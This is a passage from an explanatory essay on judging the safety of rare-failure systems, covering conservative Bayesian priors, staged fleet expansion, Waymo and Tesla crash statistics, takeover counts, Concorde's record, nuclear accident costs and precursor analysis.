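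### Assuming the worst prior

Few experts can say how likely they think every possible failure rate is, so analysts often use a mathematically convenient curve to supply the probabilities. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that such a curve adds unjustified assumptions. These would hardly matter if there were thousands of failures to learn from, but when there are none, the result can depend mainly on the choice of curve.

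Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced, avoids the curve. The assessor states only one or two beliefs that they can defend. The analyst then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. Zhao and colleagues work through an example with driverless cars:

1. The assessor is 90 per cent confident, before any road testing, that the cars are at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. This means at most 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. The assessor says nothing about how the remaining 10 per cent is spread.
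2. The company wants to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.
3. The analyst looks for the prior that makes a clean record least convincing. It puts the whole 90 per cent at exactly a hundred times safer, the worst rate that fits the belief. The other 10 per cent goes just above the human rate, because cars slightly worse than human drivers are the hardest unsafe cars to detect.
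4. The odds that the cars are good enough start at 90 to 10, or 9 to 1. Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1. The clean record therefore has to be 19/9, or 2.11 times, as likely with the good cars as with the bad ones.
5. After n miles without a death, the record is e^(dn) times as likely with the good cars, where d is the difference between the two fatality rates per mile. Setting this equal to 2.11 gives

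n = ln(2.11) / (0.0000000109 − 0.000000000109) = 69 million miles.

This is a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required. With a weaker starting belief, the cars have to drive much further. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10 and 90 per cent, and the same formula gives the other two:

| Confidence before testing that the cars are 100 times safer | Miles without a death needed |
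|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 95 per cent confidence doesn't need any test driving. The method guarantees that the conclusion is no more optimistic than the stated belief allows, but it can't show that the belief is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that support for the belief could come from simulations, or from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop and that engineers can check thoroughly. It is still bold to claim 90 per cent confidence that an untried car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of assessments made before operation that went badly wrong.

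The least favourable prior also depends on the question. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues wanted a single failure probability that an engineer could safely enter into a larger calculation. Their expert was 99 per cent confident that a system failed on fewer than 0.0005 of demands. Before any tests, the worst case is that the other 1 per cent stands for a system that always fails, which gives

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0105.

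An expert's claim that seems to support a failure probability of 1 in 2,000 supports only about 1 in 95 in the worst case before testing. Testing lowers that figure quickly because a system that always fails would not survive a single test. After 50 successful demands, the worst-case failure probability has fallen to 0.000573. It then levels off and never drops below 0.0005, however many demands succeed, because the expert expressed no belief about lower values.

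To get past that limit, the expert has to make a further judgment. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues thought experts would find it easier to judge whether a simple, carefully checked program has no faults than whether a complicated one fails less than once in a very large number of demands.

### Expanding a fleet in stages

A company that cannot prove a system safe for its whole lifetime may be able to show that the system will probably operate safely for the next few months. It can then use that period of safe operation as evidence to justify the next few months. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out how fast a company can expand operation in this way.

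They start with the probability P that the system has no design fault that could cause an accident. If it has none, it will survive any amount of operation. If it has one, there is some chance u that it would have survived the operation so far. The chance that it would survive both this period and another period k times as long is u^(k+1). After a clean record, the probability of getting through the next period is therefore

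(P + (1 − P)u^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)u).

Nobody knows u, so the analyst uses the value that gives the lowest result, which is about 0.69 when P = 0.92 and k = 5. A faulty system with this value would probably have survived until now but would probably fail soon. The formula then gives a 95 per cent probability that one accident-free year will be followed by five more.

The further ahead a company wants to look, the more it has to rely on what it believed at the start. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini list the starting beliefs needed for 95 per cent confidence:

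| Future operation, compared with the past | Probability of no dangerous fault needed at the start |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as much | 50% |
| The same amount | 82% |
| 5 times as much | 92% |
| 100 times as much | 95% |

These multiples refer to total operation, which a growing fleet accumulates faster. In one example, a company runs five self-driving vehicles on a restricted site for two years and collects 120 accident-free vehicle-months, which support another 600. Five vehicles would take ten years to complete those 600 vehicle-months. If the company instead adds ten vehicles every month, the fleet will complete them in about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, it can keep the supported period above 15 months. That period grows again as the larger fleet collects its own evidence.

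The calculation suits a truck in a mine or an automatic metro train, where engineers might reasonably believe that they have removed every dangerous fault. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini do not expect anyone to believe this of a car on ordinary roads, so for such cars they use the calculation only as an approximation for early testing. If a company is 80 per cent confident that its car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident-free month with one car justifies running three cars for a month, at 90 per cent confidence.

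That leaves a 10 per cent chance of an accident, which may be tolerable for a dented bumper. A company would want a far smaller chance of a disaster that could kill hundreds of people. To be 99 per cent confident of avoiding an accident over five times as much operation as it has already completed, the company needs a starting belief of 98 per cent, so the clean record adds only one percentage point. Expanding in stages still limits the harm, because fewer people are exposed while the company knows least.

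### When failures come in runs

The calculations so far all assume that each test is independent of the one before, but failures often cluster. For example, a relief valve jammed by dirt might fail several tests in a row until someone cleans it, then work for a long time.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with one extra number, the probability that one failure is followed by another. For example, a valve that fails on 1 per cent of demands has a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests in a row if its failures are independent, which is why 300 successes count as good evidence of a lower failure rate. If its failures come in runs of ten on average, the model gives a 73 per cent chance. In the extreme case, where a valve that starts out working always keeps working, the chance is 99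 per cent, and the 300 tests give no more evidence than one.

The workshop can largely avoid this problem by testing 300 valves once each, as long as they come from different sites and batches. The software in a reactor's protection system may face real demands a year apart and restart in between, which makes independence plausible. Salako and Zhao show how an assessor who is unsure about independence can include that uncertainty in the calculation. When they did this for a nuclear protection system, they found that assuming independence could make the result extremely optimistic.

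### When the conditions or the software change

Past operation is evidence about the future only if the future is similar. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused software from Ariane 4 but flew differently, and it was lost on its first flight. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs has to be identical, not just similar. Some programs stop doing their normal job when a certain combination of inputs switches them into a maintenance mode. The developer's records usually leave this mode out. A new customer whose equipment sometimes sends that combination will see failures that do not appear in even a long and honest record.

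When operating conditions change, engineers often keep all the old evidence or discard all of it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes an option in between. In its example, a driverless car has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because bad conditions make up 9 per cent of situations in summer and 14 per cent in winter.

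After 200 failure-free situations in summer, the worst-case confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free situations from the previous winter raises it to 89.9 per cent. About 120 more summer situations would have the same effect, so the winter evidence keeps roughly an eighth of its value. More winter driving would add less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the car does no worse in summer than in winter.

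Software changes are harder to deal with. Chambers, a systems engineer, argues that changing a line of code or a parameter in a neural network invalidates all past operating hours. His example is an outage at the internet company Cloudflare on 2 July 2019, when one faulty firewall rule took down a large part of the web. A company that updated its cars once a month and had to start again each time would need about 15,000 cars driving day and night to collect Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles between updates.

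Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) defend a less strict view in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a longer version of their paper. If a separate, unchanging safety system handles most dangerous situations, the car's overall accident rate might stay roughly constant while the driving software evolves. They call this only a first approximation, because new driving software also makes new mistakes, which the safety system may not catch. For larger changes, they let the old record count to the extent that the assessor believes the new version is no worse.

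Developers usually have good reasons to think an update is an improvement, and most of the time they're right. But they have no data to check its effect on a failure that happens once in 100 million miles. A bug fix can make common failures rarer and a very rare one more likely, and nobody would notice for years.

### Failures that the log does not tell apart

Even with a stable system and independent tests, analysts depend on what someone chose to record. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a driverless car's monitor, which checks each planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by allowing a dangerous movement. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers, which would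 appear only as four failures in a less detailed log.

A low overall failure rate can hide a high rate of missed dangers. Suppose a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, only 20 of which involve a real danger, and fails four times, with two missed dangers and two false alarms. It has missed 10 per cent of the dangers it faced. If the log records only the total number of failures, an analyst can't distinguish this monitor from one that raised four false alarms and missed nothing.

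Salako and Muhammad found that analysts can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they make seemingly conservative assumptions about the missing details. The remedy is to record the type of each failure, but this requires analysts to work out what would have happened if the monitor had not intervened. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, for example, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculations that analysts judge this correctly.

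### Whether software has a failure rate

Some engineers reject this whole approach for software. A program doesn't wear out as a valve does, and it does the same thing every time it starts from the same state with the same input. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue that giving a program a constant probability of failure therefore makes little sense in most cases. They describe a program that fails when its counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. It works 65,535 times in a row and is certain to fail the next time.

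Another of Daniels and Tudor's programs can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. They would rather rely on careful development and mathematical proofs that a program meets its requirements. They point out that airliners have flown for nearly 30 years with software developed to the industry's main standard, and that no passenger aircraft has been lost because such software failed to meet its requirements. Where software contributed to accidents, the requirements were at fault.

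Littlewood and Strigini (2022) reply in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that these are examples of bad testing. Failures are random because the world determines when a program will meet an input that makes it fail. Tests of a program that uses the date have to include all the kinds of date it will encounter. They also note that citing 30 years without such a loss is itself a statistical argument, though a vague one. In their view, engineers who give up statistics lose a method that works for modest targets, as it did at Sizewell B.

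Ladkin (2022) adds in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that analysts first have to define what counts as one trial. If the program clears its memory before each trial, the counter restarts from zero and the problem disappears. Ladkin agrees with Daniels and Tudor that engineers can't just look up a number of failure-free hours in a table and apply it to their software.

The clean records in these two examples also prove less than they seem to. By the rule of three, 35,040 failure-free hours support a failure rate of no more than about one per 11,700 hours, or one every 16 months. A program that fails once in four years is well within that bound.

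The replies are convincing on the mathematics, but Daniels and Tudor still have a point about practice, because testers can only reset a counter or include a date if they know that it matters. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a case in which developers had tried to make sure that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, and assured the assessors that it didn't. When the assessors jammed those signals, the software soon stopped working properly. If nobody had jammed them, it could have run for any number of hours without revealing the problem.

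## Judging a system by its accident rate

Once a system has had a few accidents, analysts can compare its accident rate with a benchmark, the rate of a comparison group. Driverless taxis, for example, have driven hundreds of millions of miles and had some serious crashes, and their benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers on the same streets.

### Making the two rates comparable

For a fair comparison, both sides have to count the same kinds of accident over similar miles, which is harder than it sounds.

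Reporting differs most for minor crashes. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used to make companies report any contact between a driverless car and something else, however slight. Human drivers usually have to report only injuries or damage above about $1,000, and about half of all crashes are never reported to the police. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. Its cars may well have improved, but NHTSA also raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, so the 2026 figure leaves out minor crashes that the 2023 figure included.

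One way round this is to correct for the missing reports. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human rate by nearly half. With this correction, its driverless cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, compared with about 74 per cent fewer without it. Another is to count only severe crashes, which people rarely fail to report, but there are far fewer of these.

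Analysts also have to decide whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. When a driverless taxi collides with an ordinary car, the company records one crashed vehicle, so 3.3 is the right benchmark. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that was exactly as safe as human drivers look almost twice as dangerous.

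Location matters just as much. On the kinds of street that Waymo uses, human drivers have about four times as many serious crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo therefore weights each neighbourhood's human crash rate by the miles its own cars drove there. It can't adjust for time of day in the same way, because human mileage is available only as a yearly average.

The choice of benchmark can change which system appears safer. In 2026, a group called Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's for-hire cars and reported that Waymo had a significantly higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Miller (2026) rejected the finding in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*. New York is not among the five areas in Waymo's published record, so the comparison is, at the least, between different places.

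A comparison of accident rates can miss some harm even when both sides are counted by the same rule. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo car that drove onto a freeway by mistake in October 2025 and stopped in the right-hand lane. Over two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo. Police statistics leave out vehicles that weren't touched, so Waymo leaves out such cases too. If driverless cars stop in awkward places more often than people do, this rule favours them.

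The comparison also leaves out freeways. California has barred Waymo's driverless taxis from them after a string of incidents, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*.

### Three serious crashes in 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in its five areas. The company reports that they had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 per cent. This implies about 58 such crashes for human drivers (55/0.95) and about three for Waymo's cars.

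With so few crashes, chance matters a great deal. The usual model for rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. If a fleet can expect μ (mu) crashes on average, its chance of having exactly k is

e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

A 95 per cent confidence interval contains the values of μ that would not make three crashes a surprise. At the upper end, three or fewer would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

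e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.025,

which gives μ = 8.77. At the lower end, three or more would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time, which gives μ = 0.62. Dividing both by 58 puts Waymo's rate between 1 and 15 per cent of the human rate, so the reduction lies between 85 and 99 per cent. The human rate comes from billions of miles, and its own random error hardly affects the result.

The interval accounts for chance but not for mistakes in the matching. Even at the unfavourable end of the interval, those mistakes would have to make the benchmark more than six times too high for Waymo's cars to be as dangerous as human drivers. The count of three crashes may be missing a few, because Waymo marks the severity as unknown when it cannot get the police report in time, but dozens would have to be missing for Waymo's rate to match the benchmark.

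The results for single cities are much less certain. Multiplying the miles by the human rate gives the expected number in each area:

| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes expected | Observed | Highest plausible rate, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 32.1 | 2 | 22% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.2 | 1 | 60% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 | 37% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 103% |
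| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 194% |

(The last column is the upper end of the 95 per cent interval. The expected numbers add up to slightly less than 58 because Waymo rounds the rates.)

Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is good evidence that its cars are safer in Los Angeles, but cars almost twice as dangerous as human drivers could have produced the same record in Atlanta.

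A single crash can still change these figures noticeably. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 16 November 2026) describes a crash between two Waymo cars in which one person suffered life-threatening injuries. Waymo counts vehicles, so this crash could add two to its total if both cars qualify. The count for Phoenix would then rise from one to three, and the highest plausible rate would rise from 60 to about 95 per cent of the human rate, ignoring the miles driven since June. The overall reduction would fall only from 95 to 91 per cent.

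The 271.3 million miles also cover many versions of the software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats each release as a new risk for insurers.

### Fatal crashes alone

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

The Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo, which did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The first happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light when it became part of a collision involving at least five other vehicles. In September 2025, according to Waymo's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a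 motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, fell into the road after hitting the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn.

The third fatal crash happened in Dallas in August 2026. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the path of a Waymo, which had already slowed to about 5 mph. This crash is outside the count because Dallas is not one of the five areas and the crash came after June, which leaves two fatal crashes.

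A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund, can provide the benchmark. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles.

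| Crashes counted | Expected | Observed | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% lower |
| Fatal | 6 | 2 | 67% | 96% lower to 20% higher |

Waymo's low number of fatal crashes does not rule out that its cars are as dangerous as human drivers. A fleet with the human rate of fatal crashes would have had a 6 per cent chance of two or fewer. This benchmark for the human rate is also less precise than Waymo's own. It covers 2021 to 2024, leaves out Atlanta, and gives no extra weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

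Dropping both crashes because other people seem to have caused them would also require removing from the benchmark every human driver who was not at fault. If that removed half of the drivers, Waymo would have no fatal crashes where three were expected, and the interval would still reach 23 per cent above the human rate.

The 95 per cent fall in serious crashes does not necessarily mean that deaths fall by as much. The three serious crashes should include the two fatal ones, because the category covers serious injuries "or worse". Among human drivers, only about one in ten crashes in this category is fatal. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but driverless cars may be better at preventing some kinds of serious crash than others. For example, they can do little about a speeding driver who hits them from behind.

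If Waymo's fatal crashes continue at a third of the human rate, it will need about 410 million miles before the confidence interval for its rate excludes the human rate. It had passed 220 million by the end of March (Waymo, 2026) and was adding about 50 million a quarter, so it could reach that point in 2027. One or two additional fatal crashes would delay this considerably.

### The insurers' count

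Teoh and colleagues also provide an outside check on Waymo's comparisons for less severe crashes. They read the companies' reports to NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents away from public roads, and cases where a person was driving. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of the remaining 736 crashes (22 per cent) to the police.

Waymo cars without a human driver were involved in 64 crashes over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent (95 per cent interval: 60 to 75 per cent). Crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less frequent.

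Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but this figure comes from two crashes where about 1.9 were expected. The true rate in Austin could plausibly be anything from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times as high.

In San Francisco, Waymo's crash rate was only 35 per cent lower than the human benchmark. This may be partly because people there report fewer minor crashes. More than half of the human crashes in the city's police records involved an injury, compared with 29 per cent in Phoenix. If minor human crashes are missing from the records, the benchmark is too low and Waymo looks worse than it should. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76 per cent lower.

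Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgement about what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and that the companies had removed details from nearly all the reports. To be cautious, they counted every "maybe" as a yes. They also note that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. They do not think the result necessarily applies to other companies or new cities.

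They also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the car drives no better. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the size of this effect for all companies' cars without a driver on board. Among more severe crashes, 28 per cent of those involving these cars caused an injury, compared with 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. When Jang looked only at cars with passengers, the figure rose from 28 to 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore explained about 42 per cent of the gap, but they cannot explain why there are fewer crashes.

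The companies also write the reports themselves, which is another problem. Jang used a language model to read the reports and compared its answers with separate data on which part of each vehicle was hit. According to those data, the driverless car had run into the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them from the company's description. Human readers may do better, but they have to rely on the same descriptions.

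Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate an accident rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, who considers these cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but thinks the federal data are too poor to monitor a large expansion. Reading every crash report by hand will also become impractical as the fleets grow.

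### When a person is still supervising

Besides the 64 driverless crashes, Teoh and colleagues found 25 police-reportable crashes in which a person was supervising a Waymo car. They could not calculate a crash rate for these because Waymo publishes only its driverless miles. Even with the mileage, that rate would have measured the car and the supervisor together.

Suppose a car's software makes a mistake that would cause a crash once every 10,000 miles, and the driver catches 99 out of 100 of these mistakes. The car then crashes once every million miles. Another car, with nobody watching, makes such a mistake once every million miles. The two cars have the same crash rate, but without its driver the first would crash a hundred times as often.

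The driver can also make the record worse, for example by grabbing the wheel when the software was about to do the right thing. Some crashes happen only when both fail, as in Tempe in 2018, when Uber's software reacted too late and the test driver was looking away. These cases can't be told apart from the combined crash rate of driver and software.

Most of the driving automation that people can buy, such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, needs constant supervision, so its crash record always reflects the combined performance of the system and the driver.

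In November 2025, Tesla reported that cars using its supervised driving system averaged about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for American drivers in general. This roughly sevenfold difference does not account for differences in the cars or in where they were driven. Tesla's cars are newer than the average American car, and their drivers choose when to switch the system on and can switch it off when the road gets difficult. The figure also measures the driver and the system together, so it does not show what would happen if the driver fell asleep. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) discusses an earlier change to Tesla's published figures.

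When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee acting as a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. A month without a crash in such a taxi is evidence that the car and the monitor work well together. Once the company removes the monitor, it is running a different system, which has no accident record yet.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared supervised and driverless cars within San Francisco. Supervised test cars crashed about as often per mile as human Uber drivers. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often, and those of its competitor Cruise crashed more often. The data covered too few miles for firm conclusions, but the supervised average would have poorly predicted the crash rate of either company's driverless cars.

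Even sorting crashes into supervised and driverless ones takes care. In crash reports to NHTSA, Waymo lists the operator of a driverless car as "none", whereas Cruise listed it as "remote". Jang found that selecting only the crashes marked "none" between 2021 and 2024 would return 455 Waymo crashes and one other. An analyst might mistake that result for a description of the whole industry.

### What takeover counts measure

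Companies that test cars with a safety driver often count takeovers, the times when the driver takes control from the software. California published these counts for years, and people used them to rank the companies. Takeovers are far more common than crashes, so counting them seems to solve the problem of having too few crashes to estimate a rate reliably.

A takeover count measures the driver's decisions as well as the software's mistakes. Two identical cars might each make ten dangerous software mistakes in a year. If a cautious driver takes over the first car 200 times, she might catch all ten. A relaxed driver might take over the second car 12 times, catch nine and crash once. Judged by takeovers, the second car would look almost 17 times better.

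The count also falls when a company chooses easier roads or tells its drivers to wait longer before taking over from the software. It may even fall because the drivers have become complacent and are supervising less carefully.

Takeovers become more informative when engineers work out what would have happened without them. Suppose drivers took over 200 times in a million miles, and simulations show a collision in five of those cases. The company knows that its cars would probably have crashed at least five times without the drivers. It still doesn't know about unnoticed mistakes that were dangerous but happened to cause no harm. The simulations also depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

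Analysts also need a rule for takeovers that come too late. If a driver grabs the wheel just before impact, a person was technically driving when the car crashed. Teoh and colleagues counted such crashes against the automation. Under the opposite rule, a company's record would exclude any crash that the driver tried to prevent at the last second.

### Concorde before and after July 2000

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, began carrying passengers in 1976 and had no fatal accident for 24 years. On that record, it was among the safest airliners in the world. On 25 July 2000, an Air France Concorde crashed just after takeoff from Paris, killing 113 people, four of them on the ground.

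The Concorde fleet had made only about 90,000 flights, so a single fatal accident gave it a rate of 11 per million flights, when other Western airliners had roughly one per million. That accident moved Concorde from one of the best safety records to one of the worst, though its design had not changed.

Concorde's record did not give much support to either ranking. By the rule of three, 90,000 flights without a fatal accident are consistent with a rate of up to 33 per million, far higher than that of ordinary airliners. After the crash, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Concorde's rate ran from 0.3 to 62 per million, which still included the ordinary rate. An airliner that averages one fatal accident per million flights has a 9 per cent chance of having at least one in its first 90,000. The crash by itself was therefore only weak evidence that Concorde was more dangerous than other aircraft.

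One more fatal accident would hardly change the ranking of a fleet that has had 90 in 90 million flights. Anyone who ranks systems by accident rate should check how the next accident would change the order.

### When one accident outweighs all the others

An accident rate gives every accident the same weight. This works reasonably well when accidents are similarly severe, but in some industries the worst accident does more damage than all the others combined.

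In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) studied accidents and incidents at nuclear facilities. They found that accidents costing at least $20 million had become less frequent since the 1970s, and put the recent rate at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one a year worldwide. The typical accident had also become cheaper after Three Mile Island in 1979. By these measures, the industry had become much safer, but Chernobyl and Fukushima together had cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents combined.

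They described the costs with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of accidents that cost more than x is

(20 million / x)^α.

The smaller α (alpha) is, the more common the extreme accidents are. They estimated it at 0.5 to 0.6. With α = 0.5 and one accident a year, the formula gives:

| Cost of at least | Share of accidents | How often |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | all | every year |
| $2 billion | 1 in 10 | every 10 years |
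| $200 billion | 1 in 100 | every 100 years |

Each row is a hundred times as expensive as the one above but only ten times as rare, so the rare accidents contribute most of the cost. If nothing limits how large an accident can get, the average cost is infinite. The average cost of the recorded accidents jumps whenever a new worst one happens. On average, the largest accident on record makes up about half of the total cost, no matter how many accidents there have been.

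With these figures, there is a 74 per cent chance that 30 years will pass without a $200 billion accident. An average cost calculated from those 30 years would probably be far too low, even if the list of accidents was complete.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette estimated a 50 per cent chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years. Critics dispute both the cost data and the use of one model for very different reactors, much as Siu and colleagues objected to worldwide accident rates. The cost of a nuclear accident depends partly on political choices, such as how many people to evacuate and how thoroughly to clean the land, and ranking accidents by deaths would produce a different order. The high-cost end of the distribution also depends on two accidents, and the estimate leaves out any improvements since Fukushima, as Wheatley and colleagues acknowledged.

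These are good reasons to distrust the forecast of 60 to 150 years, but they weaken the argument about averages less. If Chernobyl and Fukushima had cost half as much, together they would still have cost more than twice as much as all the other accidents combined. To show that the future average is low, the industry would have to show that its plants can no longer have an accident of that size, and a falling number of small accidents cannot show that.

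Car safety is easier to judge by accident rate, because the number of people a single crash can kill is limited. With driverless cars, a single fault could do more harm, since thousands of cars run the same software and a faulty update might cause many crashes on the same day. The Poisson calculation does not account for this risk, because it treats crashes as independent.

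## Near misses and precursors as substitutes for accidents

Many systems that rarely have accidents have many near misses, which are events that could have become accidents but did not, such as two aircraft passing 300 feet apart. A precursor is an event or condition that completes part of a known path to an accident, such as a relief valve that has rusted shut. To estimate an accident rate from such events, analysts count them, estimate the chance that each would have become an accident, and multiply.

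### What the count can add

Suppose a country has 1,000 pressure vessels. Their controllers jam about 100 times a year, and operators miss the alarm in about ten of those cases. The relief valve then nearly always opens, and the vessel survives. If workshop tests show that 1 valve in 100 sticks, the country can expect about one burst every ten years. The owners would need decades to estimate this rate by counting bursts, but they can estimate the near-miss rate fairly accurately within a few years.

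Now suppose that nobody has tested the valves, and that the owners have seen 30 near misses and no burst in three years. By the rule of three, the valves stick in at most 3 of 30 near misses, so there is at most one burst a year (10 near misses a year × 0.1). Applying the rule directly to three years without a burst gives the same limit (3/3), because the number of near misses cancels out. Counting near misses improves the estimate only if the analysts know from another source how often a near miss turns into an accident.

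### Heinrich's triangle

Safety managers have often relied on a fixed ratio instead of estimating this chance. The best-known ratio comes from Herbert Heinrich's 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, counted 29 accidents with minor injuries and 300 with none for every accident with a major injury. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Nobody can check the ratio, because the files behind it have not survived.

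Heinrich was describing accidents of the same kind, such as slips on the same oily floor. Many managers have read the triangle more broadly and expected fewer minor injuries of any kind to mean fewer disasters. This expectation fails when the injuries and the disasters have different causes. A plant that hands out better gloves and shoes will have fewer cuts and falls, but its relief valves will stick as often as before.

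The injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery fell in the years before an explosion killed 15 workers there in 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken its improving injury figures for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

Statistics from other industries support the same conclusion. *Accidents and fatal accidents* (Saloniemi and Oksanen, 1998) found that the rates of fatal and non-fatal accidents in Finnish construction moved in opposite directions. *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Wang, 2000) found that American airlines with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a lower risk of death for passengers. Fatal crashes are so rare that this is weak evidence, and careful airlines may report more incidents, but either way a low incident count is a poor reason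 to think an airline safe.

### Scoring precursors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates the chance of an accident separately for each event. Lewis and colleagues recommended this in their 1978 review of the Reactor Safety Study, and the commission started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme the following year.

NRC analysts put the event into the plant's event trees and fault trees. They assign a failure probability of 1 to everything that failed and keep the usual failure probability for everything that worked, since it might not have worked. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that an event like this one would have damaged the reactor core.

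The same method works for a pressure vessel. If the controller jams and the operator shuts off the feed, the score is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, the chance that the operator and the valve would both have failed. If the operator misses the alarm and the valve opens, the score is 0.01. A hidden fault, such as a valve that has been stuck shut for six months, also gets a score. The chance of a burst during that time was 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005, compared with 0.00005 for a working valve, so the fault added 0.00495.

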